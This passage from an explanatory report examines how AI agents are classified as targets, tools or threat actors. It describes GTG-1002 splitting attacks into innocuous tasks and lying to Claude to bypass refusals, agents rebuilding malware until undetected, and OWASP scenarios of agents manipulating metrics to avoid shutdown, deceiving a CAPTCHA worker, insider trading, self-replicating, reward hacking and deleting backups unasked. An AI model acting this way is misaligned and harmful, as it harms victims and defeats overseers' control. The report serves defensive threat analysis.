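| Writing malware, the main part of developing capabilities | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
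| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Anthropic first detected the accounts, and Guru and colleagues then selected the ones with enough detail to map. Attackers who use other companies' models, or run a model on their own computers, do not appear. The percentages therefore describe how the people Anthropic caught misused Claude, and the proportions among attackers in general could be quite different.

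Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat profile of the person or group behind it, the model's contribution to the harm they requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Requests for help with finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing, a common way of getting in, fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest, but they support the view that attackers have begun to use AI in later stages of their operations.

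The score adds its components, whereas traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total risk zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user intended no harm, but an additive score is still above zero because the exploit is dangerous. Their method therefore allows for risk without intent, which the STIX definition of a threat actor does not. However, it scores only accounts and techniques, not the model. Because the study treats each account as an actor, it cannot show whether the AI system was one too.

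### What ATT&CK does not record

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) draws on this study to argue that ATT&CK is incomplete. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, but according to Guru and colleagues, ATT&CK has no category for the way an AI system chains the steps together, decides during the attack what to try next, and carries on without a human. They propose adding categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing changes to the framework with MITRE.

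The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts whose activity they could map. Their point about the connections between steps does not depend on that fit. They found that the number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The median account used 16 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so an analyst who judges risk by counting techniques will misjudge many attackers.

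One could reply that ATT&CK was never meant to record who makes the decisions, since a human team leader who tells colleagues which server to attack next is not using a technique either. On this view, the missing information belongs in a profile of the attacker, alongside the group's size and skills. That would keep the matrix simple but make it harder to compare groups by their orchestration, which Guru and colleagues regard as the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest. A shared label for orchestration would help with that comparison wherever MITRE put it.

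### GTG-1002

The clearest example of such orchestration is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

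The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to widely available security-testing tools. After a human operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

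This deception partly resembles the confused deputy, since Claude was misled about whom it was working for. But Claude had no legitimate access to the victims' networks to misuse, so it had to find vulnerabilities and steal credentials. The lie got round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, so the model was arguably a target at that step, before it became a tool in the intrusions that followed.

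Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the most important transitions: from reconnaissance to active exploitation, from collecting credentials to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and entering the system. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation.

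These are Anthropic's own estimates, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. The rate reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed each command. An ordinary script can work that fast too, so speed alone does not show how much the model decided. The more persuasive evidence is that Claude tailored exploits to the vulnerabilities it found and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

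Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors in their study used about as many. It differed from them in how much of the attack sequence the AI system ran.

Whether "tool" is accurate depends on whose goals the attack serves, not on how much of the work the AI does. The 10 to 20% of the work that humans kept included choosing the victims and deciding whether to proceed. Even if they had handed over the approvals as well, and Claude had done all the tactical work, the espionage would still have served the group that ordered it. "Tool" would become inaccurate if Claude began attacking organisations that the group had not chosen and had no interest in. Anthropic reports that humans selected the organisations and Claude decided which systems to try inside a victim's network.

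Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which served nobody. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Under the test, these errors are faults within an operation in which Claude was otherwise a tool.

Less than a year later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The human operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.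 In an intrusion by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours.

### One actor or two?

Suppose an operator tells an AI system to steal a named company's trade secrets, and the system selects every step from there. One view is that the operator is the only actor, because the operator wanted the secrets, chose the victim and will benefit from the theft. Police can arrest the operator, and a government can impose sanctions on the state behind them, but neither measure works against a model. Anthropic follows this convention by applying its label GTG ("Generative Threat Group") to those who abuse AI, not to the AI. Lawyers divide responsibility in a similar way. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) discusses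 how to allocate it among developers, deployers and users, with no share for the agent.

This answer works well for assigning blame but less well for predicting what will happen next. Threat analysts traditionally make such predictions by studying an attacker's skills and habits. If the AI system selects the steps, analysts may learn little about those steps from the operator's skills. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because one person with an AI system can now run a campaign that used to require a skilled team.

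In the second answer, there are two actors, a human who sets the aim and an AI system that selects the steps. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, comes close to this view in a passage quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance: "A compromised agent represents a more capable adversary." Unit 42 points to the agent's ability to devise adaptive strategies and extend its influence to other agents. This description is practical for defenders because someone trying to contain an intrusion while the human operator is inactive needs to know what the system can do, which tools it has and how it responds when a route is blocked.

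If an AI system counts as a second actor alongside the person directing it, analysts must decide which other tools count too. A computer worm also selects the next machine to infect, and few analysts would call it a second attacker. A supporter of counting two actors could argue that a worm follows rules its author wrote, whereas an AI agent can devise a step its operator never considered. But that is a difference of degree, so analysts would still have to judge how much invention makes a system an actor. Counting the system as an actor could also give the operator an excuse, since a person who ordered a theft might blame the system for how it was done.

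The first answer is better for classification because it gives the same result whether the system does 10% of the work or all of it, and it keeps the person who wanted the harm in the record. The record can separately state who or what selected the steps, which preserves the insight behind the second answer. An analyst would then describe GTG-1002 as a human group using an AI system as a tool, with the system selecting most of the tactical steps and humans approving the major ones.

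The test gives a different result when the person's aim is harmless. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Calling the man the threat actor would misrepresent what he asked for. Gyms invite people to book classes, so the gym had authorised his aim, even if it had no places left. The assistant itself chose hacking as the means, so under the test it was the threat actor. The case would be harder if he had told it to get him into the class by any means necessary, because he would have accepted in advance whatever it chose to do.

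## Excessive agency: harm with no attacker

A developer who connects a language model to other software decides in advance what the model can do there. OWASP's entry on excessive agency is about that decision and applies whether or not anyone attacks the system. The entry has been on OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications since the 2023 edition, about two years before the agentic list came out.

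### Too much power for the job

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Some of the common triggers it lists involve no attacker. A harmless but badly written prompt can make the model invent something, or the model may perform poorly. The other triggers are prompt injections, which may come from a malicious user, a compromised extension (OWASP's word for a tool or plugin) that the model called earlier, or a compromised agent working alongside it.

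OWASP gives three root causes, and a system may have more than one of them:

- **Excessive functionality**: the extension can do more than the job needs. A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository, but the chosen extension can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions**: other systems accept more from the extension than the job needs. An extension meant only to read a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.
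- **Excessive autonomy**: nobody has to confirm high-impact actions. An extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user first.

Excessive functionality concerns the commands built into an extension, while excessive permissions concern what the connected system allows it to do. For example, an extension with a delete command can't erase a record if its database account is read-only.

One OWASP scenario involves excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. Instructions in a malicious email cause the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Without relying on the model to detect the attack, the developer could have prevented this by using an extension that can only read mail, limiting it to read-only access to the mail service, or requiring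 the user to press "send" on every message.

That scenario has an attacker, but the same measures would stop an assistant from sending a confidential message by mistake. OWASP attributes no aims to the model in either case. It describes a developer who grants agency and a model that malfunctions, so responsibility falls on whoever gave an unreliable component too much power. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, similarly locates the problem in the tools and credentials the model can access rather than in what it says.

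In NIST's vocabulary, excessive agency is a vulnerability, and the threat source is whatever makes the model produce the harmful output. Zenity calls a model with tools and too many permissions "a standing incident that’s just waiting for a trigger". A security team can look for the vulnerability in an agent's settings before anything goes wrong.

### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency was eighth of the ten entries in OWASP's 2023/24 list. The definition in *LLM08*, a copy of that entry, listed prompt injection and "just a poorly-performing model" among the possible causes. OWASP moved the entry up to sixth in the 2025 edition, added "manipulated" to the definition and listed compromised peer agents among the triggers.

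The 2026 edition of the list, published in early August, ranks excessive agency third. The definition and three causes match those of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), so a broader definition does not explain the rise. In an article from the security vendor ReversingLabs, Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to what companies now build. He says most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but agents with lasting memory and access to files had become the norm by 2026.

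The code for excessive agency changes with its rank. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), LLM03 meant supply chain risks in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026. An incident report that cites a code without a year is therefore ambiguous.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions ranked risks only by practitioners' votes on which matter most. For 2026, votes carried 75% of the weight and data on recorded incidents carried 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records. They identified 6,639 incidents (86%) with enough detail to sort.

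The project leads kept most of the weight on the vote because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people doing the work. The incident data's quarter of the weight was still enough to move an entry where the votes and the incidents differed sharply.

| Entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first; incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten |
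| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 | Voters drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom; incidents put it near the top |

Voters ranked prompt injection above its incident count, a gap that OWASP attributes to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers preferred easier methods, or if victims did not recognise injections. Without other evidence, the same argument could justify any entry that voters rank above its incident count. Evidence from outside the databases would help, such as records of blocked attempts or tests on undefended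 systems. In the OpenClaw demonstrations that MITRE analysed, researchers repeatedly got injected instructions to work, which supports OWASP's judgement better than the low count does.

Practitioners' votes and incidents agree on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says in the release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that they agree more clearly on this entry than on any other. His company sells controls for agents, but Help Net Security also reports the agreement. The agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would be, because practitioners read about incidents and may vote accordingly.

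Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products that many customers use. If one company gives its storage agent delete rights it does not need, the product may have no flaw to report, and the company has little reason to publicise any resulting loss. The data may therefore understate excessive agency that customers create through their own settings. Incident counts also omit the agents that ran without trouble, so more incidents may mean only that companies deployed more agents.

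The third-place ranking also doesn't show how often agents do harm without an attacker, because the definition disregards the cause and counts both hijacked and confused agents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, based on the position of misinformation. The ranking doesn't support that conclusion, because it reflects how often incidents occurred, and frequent failures aren't necessarily expensive.

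### When a model "becomes an actor"

The project leads also distinguish between OWASP's two lists. The LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The risk moves to the agentic list "the moment that model becomes an actor", they write in a passage quoted by Help Net Security. They give three signs that a model is an actor: it can call tools, it remembers earlier sessions, and its output has effects in other systems.

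"Actor" here means something that acts, and none of these marks concerns the model's goals. A scheduling assistant that books meetings, remembers its user's preferences and fills other people's calendars is an actor in OWASP's sense, even if it is harmless. To be a threat actor, it would have to cause or threaten a security incident and, under stricter definitions, also intend harm.

All four storage agents in the backup example have tools and can cause serious consequences. If they also keep memory between sessions, all four are actors in OWASP's sense, including the one an attacker used as a tool. Under the test that distinguishes targets, tools and actors, only the cost-cutting agent is an actor. OWASP's boundary therefore does not imply that AI models have become threat actors.

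It is also hard to apply to borderline cases. A coding assistant that can delete files but keeps no state between sessions has two of the three marks, and the leads' sentence leaves open whether two are enough. Mend.io advises companies to classify each AI component by whether it can call tools, whether it keeps state between sessions, and what it can write to. This information is useful even when it is unclear which list to use.

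Excessive agency fits the boundary awkwardly. It always involves a tool or some other connection through which the model's output takes effect, because a model that only returns text to a reader cannot delete anything. Yet OWASP has kept the entry on the LLM list and ranked it higher. Continuity is part of the reason, since Zenity notes that all ten classes of risk carried over from 2025. Removing the entry would also leave a team that uses only the LLM list without its main warning about permissions.

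The better justification is that excessive agency describes how someone built the application. Even a simple application with one extension and no memory can have too much power, as the mail assistant did. The agentic list, including its entry on rogue agents, covers what an agent does with its power. Invicti reports that the 2026 text on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list for cases where the model is an actor. Zenity's guide, written by a co-lead of the 2026 edition, recommends using the two lists together, which is more accurate than saying the risk moves from one to the other. But one incident can then appear on both lists, so adding their counts would not give a reliable total.

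DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes three concentric rings that show how OWASP's ten risks connect. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain, and poisoned data or models. Excessive agency is one of the amplifiers in the middle ring. The centre holds three impacts: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

The diagram follows the path of an attack, so it works well for the planted instruction, which enters by prompt injection and does its damage through the agent's excessive power. The definition also covers accidents, but the outer ring has no entry point for the misread request or the cost-cutting, because nobody injected or poisoned anything. The centre also omits the destruction of backups, even though, according to the 2025 entry, excessive agency can affect the integrity and availability of data.

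The leads' main advice has a similar slant. They tell developers to build systems in which nothing important breaks when the model "is fooled", which suggests that somebody is fooling it. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's release, Wilson says that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", which is closer to the definition. But even "fail" poorly describes an agent that reduces the storage bill as its operator asked.

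### Two deletions under one entry

Version (c) of the backup example, in which the agent misread a request, is a straightforward case of excessive agency. The agent had delete rights it didn't need (excessive permissions), and nobody had to confirm the deletion (excessive autonomy). In version (d), in which the agent was cutting costs, it may have needed the right to delete some files. The excess was that this right extended to the backups and that the agent could use it there without approval. OWASP's word "malfunction" fits version (d) only loosely, because the agent worked as built. But the entry still covers it, because the deletion was unexpected and OWASP accepts any cause.

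Under this entry, the two versions differ only in the rights each company had granted its agent. If both agents had held the same rights, an analyst would record the same root causes for both. The analyst could not use the entry to record that one agent misunderstood its task while the other chose deletion as a way to complete it.

The misinformation entry comes closer to separating them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the 2026 text, the entry covers incorrect output credible enough to influence an agent's action, and the causes include ambiguous prompts. An agent that wrongly concludes that the backups are "old files" fits this description, but the cost-cutting agent need not have been wrong about anything. An analyst could use both entries to rule out a factual mistake in version (d), but neither would describe what the agent did instead.

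OWASP ignores the difference, which often helps with prevention. The company can have its storage service refuse to delete backups unless a person approves. If that person checks properly, the rule would prevent both losses, and it would also work against the planted instruction. The team does not have to know whether its agent is more likely to misread a request or to cut costs too eagerly. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, also quoted by ReversingLabs, gives another reason to rely on permissions: they can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic.

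Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to this approach in the same article. He argues that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may leave an organisation less secure. He adds that an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

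Whether an agent's agency is "excessive" depends on what its task requires. That is easy to establish for an agent that summarises email and much harder for one that has to reduce costs, because nobody can list beforehand every change that might save money. Fast feedback on its changes is little use if the first failure destroys the only backups, so the case for requiring approval is strongest where a step cannot be undone, even if the agent has wide freedom elsewhere.

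The difference between versions (c) and (d) matters once a rule forbids deleting backups. Suppose the storage service refuses the deletion and the agent looks for another route. In version (c), the employee can stop it by explaining that "old files" does not include the backups. In version (d), the agent is still trying to reduce the bill, so it might shorten the retention period to make the backups expire sooner, or switch off the job that creates new ones. Neither step breaks the rule, but the company could still end up with no backups.

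The entry focuses on the rights an agent holds and doesn't prompt an assessor to consider how resourcefully the agent will combine the rights that remain. An analyst could still call each of these routes a further case of excessive agency, and a developer who foresaw them all could close them. OWASP also recommends logging an agent's activity and limiting the rate of its actions, but notes that these measures only limit the damage. The logs might reveal the change to the retention period if somebody knew to look for it. In version (d), the company also needs to change the objective, for example by asking for savings that leave every backup in place and restorable.

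## Rogue agents in the OWASP agentic lists

The "rogue agents" entry (ASI10) in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents whose own behaviour is the problem. For example, removing a cost-cutting agent's permissions one by one would not address the reason it keeps looking for ways to lower the bill. The entry also covers agents that an attacker has corrupted. Earlier in 2025, OWASP had listed these as two separate threats, and combining them causes much of the confusion about ASI10.

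### Two threats in the 2025 guide

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published its first guide to threats and mitigations in February 2025. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1 of that guide, came out in December and lists seventeen threats, up from the original fifteen.

Threat T7 is "misaligned and deceptive behaviors". In the guide's main table, OWASP describes it as agents taking harmful or disallowed actions because they reason deceptively or misinterpret their goals. The agents develop these strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes T7 from hallucination, in which a model produces false information, because it attributes misaligned behaviour to advanced reasoning rather than random error.

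Later in the guide, a walkthrough for assessing a system describes T7 again, this time with attackers. Here the threat occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection, or when they exploit an AI system's tendency to bypass constraints in order to reach its goals. The five scenarios that follow support the table instead, because none of them has an attacker:

- A stock-trading agent puts profit targets first and makes unauthorised trades or orders restricted materials.
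- An agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, by claiming to have a vision impairment.
- A drone in a military simulation treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission.
- An agent trades shares illegally on confidential information about mergers.

In each scenario the agent chooses a harmful step as a means to something else, which makes it an actor under the test for distinguishing targets, tools and actors. The scenarios show what OWASP means, but they are weak evidence that agents behave this way. OWASP says only that the drone "reportedly" did.

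Threat T13 is "rogue agents in multi-agent systems", where several agents divide up work and rely on each other's output. OWASP defines these as "malicious or compromised" agents that operate outside normal monitoring, take unauthorised actions or leak data. Adversaries may introduce them, or they may arise from compromised components. In one scenario, a rogue agent impersonates the agent that approves payments. In another, it sends a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, so that each approves a fragment and no person checks the whole. In a third, a compromised agent carries an "infectious backdoor", hidden logic in its reasoning that other agents absorb from its output.

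"Rogue" has the same hostile meaning elsewhere in the guide. In a scenario about stolen privileges, for instance, an attacker creates a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

OWASP lists both threats because they depend on different features of a system. In the six-step walkthrough, T7 comes under the first step, which is to determine whether the agent decides for itself how to achieve its goals. T13 comes under the last, which is to determine whether several agents interact. A company with a single storage agent therefore needs to consider T7 but can skip T13.

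The two threats also differ in cause, since T7 usually starts with the agent's own reasoning and T13 with an adversary. This leaves a gap when one agent in a group turns harmful without an attacker. T7 covers that agent's behaviour, but only T13, which assumes an adversary, covers how a bad agent exploits the others' trust.

### From seventeen threats to ten

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025, after more than a year of research and review. OWASP credits over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments on an early public draft. An expert review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team and Zenity.

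The launch post presents the ten entries as a response to incidents and names an example for six of them. It gives no votes or incident counts like those behind OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications, so readers can't tell why rogue agents came tenth or whether that position means they are rare.

The longer threat guide remains in use. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes the Top 10 as one of five connected OWASP documents, alongside a threat taxonomy, a method for modelling threats to an architecture, a set of security controls and a governance guide. OWASP updated the threat guide to match the Top 10 but kept T7 and T13 as separate threats, which the Top 10 combines in one entry.

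The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) praises the OWASP lists for turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test, but says they cover only the most prominent risks and give little detail on how attacks appear in practice. ASI10 lacks detail on what causes an agent to go rogue. This gap shows in OWASP's inconsistent classification of a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database. The December guide lists the case under supply chain attacks, while the launch post uses it as the example of a rogue agent.

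### What ASI10 covers

Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson on the entry, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully or deceptively. Each action may look reasonable on its own, but the harm comes from the pattern of actions, so a control that checks one action at a time can miss it.

According to PointGuard AI, the entry covers the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge from what it is supposed to do, while other entries cover the initial intrusion. Prompt injection, goal hijack (ASI01) or supply chain tampering (ASI04) may start the divergence, but an agent is rogue because of how it acts afterwards.

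In the backup example, if the storage agent obeys the instruction planted in the document once, deletes the backups and returns to its usual work, goal hijack and tool misuse cover the whole incident. If it keeps deleting each night's new backup after the company has removed the document, the later deletions fall under ASI10.

PointGuard AI lists five patterns. The likely causes below are a judgement based on the scenarios that vendors give for the entry.

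| Pattern | What the agent does | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Goal drift and scheming | Pursues a hidden objective while appearing to comply | An attacker or the agent's own reasoning |
| Workflow hijacking | Takes over a trusted process, such as payment approval, and redirects it | Usually an attacker |
| Collusion and self-replication | Coordinates with other agents or copies itself, so that shutting one down is not enough | Usually an attacker, but possibly the agent's own reasoning |
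| Reward hacking | Does well on its assigned measure in a way that defeats the purpose | A measure that fails to capture what the operator wants |
| Persistent unauthorised behaviour | Carries on after defenders have removed the malicious source | An attacker |

In one example of scheming, from the security vendor Aikido, an approval agent silently lets unsafe actions through. Self-replication requires more access. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* describes how a compromised agent can copy itself across the network using provisioning APIs, which let software create new servers and accounts. The copies use up resources and make the agent harder to remove.

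One incident can fit several of these patterns because they describe different aspects of misbehavior. Reward hacking explains why an agent misbehaves, while persistence describes how long it continues. The cost-cutting agent could hack its reward by deleting backups, hide the deletion from its operator and then teach other agents to do the same. That incident would fit three patterns, but only reward hacking would identify its cause.

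### "Malicious or compromised"

The words "malicious or compromised" suit T13 well. An attacker can bring a malicious agent into a system or compromise one that is already there, and in both cases an outsider is responsible for the hostile agent.

ASI10 also describes rogue agents as "malicious" or "compromised", but it covers a wider range of cases. One of its scenarios is the deletion carried out by the cost-cutting agent. Nobody had compromised that agent, and it is hard to call it malicious when it aimed only to reduce the bill. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise introduce rogue agents through misalignment and self-directed action, which is much closer to T7 than to T13. OWASP seems to have taken the name and definition from T13 and much of the content from T7.

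If "malicious" describes behaviour, it adds nothing to the definition, which already requires the agent to act harmfully or deceptively. This reading would also depart from ordinary security usage, in which malicious software is written or altered by somebody to do harm. One could still use it to defend the wording, since the cost-cutting agent would then qualify because what it does is harmful. SecureFlag writes of agents that "become malicious", which suggests that an agent could turn malicious without anyone making it so.

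The statement of scope offers a better solution. If ASI10 covers only what happens after divergence begins, an analyst can apply it without deciding whether an attacker, a badly chosen measure or the agent's own reasoning started it, and the definition's first three words matter little. OWASP probably intends the entry to work this way, given the mix of patterns it covers.

Even so, "divergence" fits some of those patterns better than others, because it suggests an agent that once behaved properly and then changed. A hijacked agent did change, when it read the attacker's text. The cost-cutting agent may never have changed. Its operator asked for a smaller bill, and it pursued that goal from its first day, eventually by deleting the backups. It departed from what the operator wanted but not from its own earlier behaviour, so monitoring that compares an agent with its own past might raise no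 alarm until the deletion itself.

Snyk divides drift into three kinds. In objective reinterpretation, the agent's understanding of its task shifts. In proxy optimisation, it pursues something measurable, such as how often people open a document, instead of the real goal. In constraint-satisfying misbehaviour, it finds actions that comply with the rules but work against the system's purpose. Reinterpretation may be only a fault that explaining the task would fix, while an agent rewarded for a proxy is a threat actor. Snyk's division is therefore more useful than the word "rogue" for working out what went wrong.

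Snyk stretches the term further by comparing rogue agents to a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a deployment error left a server running dormant code from 2003. Each trade was valid and authorised, and there was no attacker. The case shows how quickly authorised actions can add up to a disaster, but in this reference's terms the cause was a fault, because the old code ran as written and was not choosing means to an objective.

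### One search index, three possible causes

Ignoring the cause helps during an incident. A security team that sees an agent sending files out of the company can stop it before anyone knows whether an attacker is involved. The entry also keeps defenders from closing a case too early. In SecureFlag's scenario, the coding agent goes on leaking data after the poisoned web page is gone.

Snyk's lesson describes Indexer, a fictional agent that reads documents from approved repositories and updates a company's search index. Indexer works well for months, and people stop looking at its logs. Then it reads a document written like an internal memo, which recommends broad coverage and describes engagement as the best sign of a document's value. Nothing in the document looks like a command, but Indexer treats it as guidance on how to understand its task.

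Indexer starts following links to files outside the approved repositories, which its permissions allow. Other agents, including one that certifies the company's compliance, begin to rely on the larger index. Indexer then ranks security advisories as unimportant because few people open them. The advisories are still in storage, but searches no longer find them. As a result, a compliance review misses a known vulnerability, and staff handling an incident miss a warning about an active threat.

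Snyk uses the story to separate two kinds of authority, permissions and influence. Indexer's permissions never grew, but as more agents and people relied on its output, it gained influence over what the whole company could find and became harder to remove. A record of its permissions would not show this change.

When the company investigates, it finds no exploit, malicious code or policy breach, and Snyk concludes that the failure is behavioural. But the story also contains what Snyk calls a poisoned document, which the investigators evidently missed. The story does not say who wrote the document, although that matters a great deal.

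If an intruder wrote the memo to keep security advisories out of sight, Indexer was a tool, and the intruder may have planted other documents for other agents. If a colleague wrote it in good faith as advice for people designing the search page, no outsider was involved, and the cause was a fault in Indexer, which mistook the advice for an instruction to itself. In a third version there is no memo. The company scores Indexer on engagement, and Indexer becomes a threat actor when it learns to bury unpopular documents because this raises its score. The search index could look the same in all three versions, and ASI10 would apply to each.

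The company's next steps would depend on the cause. If an intruder was responsible, it should search for other planted documents and find out how the intruder got in. If the memo was innocent, it needs a way to tell Indexer which documents contain instructions for it. If the scoring was to blame, restoring a clean copy of the agent wouldn't help, because the same scoring would lead the copy to bury the same documents. Snyk recognises part of this problem, warning that organisations can't distinguish drift from compromise unless they contain an agent quickly and preserve its state, including its memory and recent tool calls.

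In 2024 Trend Micro complained that community efforts to assess AI risk, including OWASP's, did not link causality with the context of an attack. ASI10 puts both kinds of cause under one heading, but the link is still missing because the entry has no field for recording which cause applied.

### Counting rogue agents

The loss of information also affects statistics. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, assigns OWASP's agentic codes to the 451 records that fall within the list's scope. Of these records, 350 have more than one code, and the average is 2.14 codes per record.

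The registry's coding rule for ASI10 requires that an agent behave harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, and adds "including adversary-operated agent use". An attacker's own agent can therefore count as rogue even when it runs exactly as the attacker wishes. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of behavioural integrity, because such an agent is doing what its operator set it up to do. Lacking authorisation from its victims does not distinguish it from any other tool used in a crime.

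The broad rule causes few problems for the registry's own purpose. The registry uses the codes as a searchable index of mechanisms and warns against treating them as measures of severity or real-world risk. A researcher looking for incidents with harmful agents would rather find too many than too few. But the ASI10 records include espionage tools and hijacked assistants, so their total overstates the number of agents that turned against their operators. Counting only those agents would require going back to each record to establish who intended the harm.

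### Incompatible readings of one entry

Companies that explain the list to their customers resolve its ambiguity in different ways. The table shows how some of them describe a rogue agent and whether each description covers the cost-cutting deletion.

| Source | Rogue agents are | Does the cost-cutting agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0, an identity-management company | Compromised | No, because nobody compromised it |
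| Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* | Compromised or malicious | Only if an agent can be malicious without an attacker |
| Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* | Misaligned | Yes |
| Aikido | Compromised or misaligned | Yes, and it appears among the examples |
| TechRepublic | Compromised or misaligned | Yes, though it must also "act maliciously" |

Auth0 and Zealynx differ most on what makes an agent rogue. Auth0 says rogue agents can pursue hidden and deceptive goals, but only once they are compromised. Zealynx, which audits software security, calls ASI10 the list's umbrella item for misalignment in deployed systems, including reward hacking, deceptive compliance and "helpful" agents that quietly exceed the authority their users thought they had granted. It describes a rogue agent as one that systematically departs from what its operator intended, not merely one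 that outside input has tricked.

These differences could affect what a company buys. One vendor might test for ASI10 by planting malicious text and checking whether the agent recovers once the text is removed. Another might give the agent a badly chosen target and observe how the agent pursues it. Both could truthfully claim to cover ASI10, yet an agent could pass either test and fail the other. Besides checking which entries a product covers, a buyer would need to ask which causes of rogue behavior it addresses.

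Aikido's phrase "compromised or misaligned" fits the patterns and scenarios best. It covers both the coding agent that keeps leaking data and the cost optimiser that deletes backups, without calling the optimiser malicious. It wouldn't identify the cause of a particular incident, but an investigator would at least know to look for both compromise and misalignment.

Even with this change, ASI10 would not be the only entry that covers misalignment. LatticeFlow AI lists misalignment as one cause of tool misuse, so the cost-cutting agent's deletion can also fall under that entry. The ASI10 code is more informative if the agent hides what it did or keeps looking for new ways to do it.

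### Cascading failures and misplaced trust

The two entries before ASI10 also describe harm that may or may not involve an attacker. ASI08, cascading failures, covers an initial defect that grows until it affects the whole system, according to SC Media's summary of OWASP's account. Signs include rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's data to another's, and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action.

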